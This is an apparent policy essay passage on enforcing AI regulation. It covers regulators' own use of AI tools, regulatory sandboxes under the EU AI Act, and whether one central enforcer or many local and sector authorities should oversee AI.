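AI can also do part of the regulator's work. An AI agent can write the code for a paired-CV test, run it overnight and search thousands of pages of a company's technical documents for error rates. For an authority with one engineer, that could save weeks on each case.

People still need to check the results of AI tools. Suppose an authority uses AI to scan 10,000 job adverts, 200 of which break the law. If the tool catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 5% of the rest, a person has to separate 180 unlawful adverts from 490 lawful ones. In court, somebody has to explain how the tool reached its result, as the draft American rule on AI evidence would require. An authority might also rely on a model from a company it supervises, which could be a problem if the model is poor at finding that company's faults.

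Regulatory sandboxes could also help, because staff learn about a technology while they supervise a company's trial of it. Financial regulators have the most experience with them. The UK opened the first sandbox for financial technology in 2016, and 19 EU countries had one by 2024, according to *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act*. Evidence on their results is limited. Investment in financial start-ups tends to be higher after a country opens a sandbox, but countries that were about to attract investors anyway may have been more likely to open one. Policymakers around the world report mixed effects on competition.

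Sandboxes use a lot of staff time for the benefit of a few companies. If each of ten participants takes a quarter of a specialist's time, an authority with twelve specialists loses a fifth of its capacity for inspections. Advice desks can reach many more small firms and answer them sooner. Taking part in an AI sandbox also gives a company no legal presumption that its product complies, so an authority may set one up and attract few applicants. *Operationalising AI Regulatory Sandboxes under the EU AI Act* recommends common EU rules and guidance for national sandboxes rather than a single central sandbox. A sandbox shared by several countries, which the Act allows, would probably suit the smallest authorities best.

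### One strong enforcer or many

Supporters of a central enforcer think that a product sold everywhere needs one proper check, and that companies cannot choose a lenient enforcer when there is only one. *The architecture of supervision* (2019) makes this case for banks and adds that a large supervisor can spread its costs and see risks across the whole sector.

Defenders of federated regulation reply with Brandeis's argument that states can experiment with different policies. They also value the kind of local knowledge that seems to have dropped out of the banks' risk models. A German official is more likely to notice hiring software misreading apprenticeship certificates, and an Estonian official to notice a chatbot giving worse safety warnings in Estonian. With several enforcers, others can also act when one fails or changes its priorities. Massachusetts, for instance, could still reach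 its settlement with Earnest when federal agencies gave disparate-impact cases their lowest priority.

Similar disputes arise when states supervise national companies. In September 2026, the National Association of Insurance Commissioners defended state supervision of insurers' private credit investments in a reply to Senator Elizabeth Warren, according to Insurance Journal's *Insurance Regulators Defend State-Led Model in Reply to Warren* (2026). State regulators have an interest in keeping their powers, as do federal agencies that want to take them over.

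Sharing tools weakens one advantage of having many enforcers, which is that one may catch what another misses. If twelve insurance departments use the same questionnaire, they share its gaps. The pilot lets each state add its own questions, an option worth keeping in the final version.

A central regulator is well suited to enforcing rules on building the most advanced models. Few companies make these models, testing them is expensive, and the same model reaches every country, so local knowledge adds little. Ball worries that a central regulator could be slow or politically exposed, which is a reason to keep a modest backstop. For example, states could be allowed to demand published safety plans, which takes far less skill than evaluating a model.

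Local and sector enforcers are well placed to oversee hiring, lending and medical software because they know the field and receive the complaints. Many of them will need a shared laboratory, since the same product is used in many places and few authorities can test it alone. Where a fixed test is possible, they can use it and reserve the laboratory for harder cases. Almost any consumer protection office can enforce a duty to label chatbots, because its staff only need to check the website for the label.

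It is harder to decide who should enforce AI rules when governments themselves use AI. A local enforcer knows the police force or benefits office that uses the software, but its budget may come from the ministers in charge of that force or office. An outside body with the right to step in would help. The European Central Bank, for example, can take over supervising a smaller bank from the national authority when it considers that necessary for consistently high standards.
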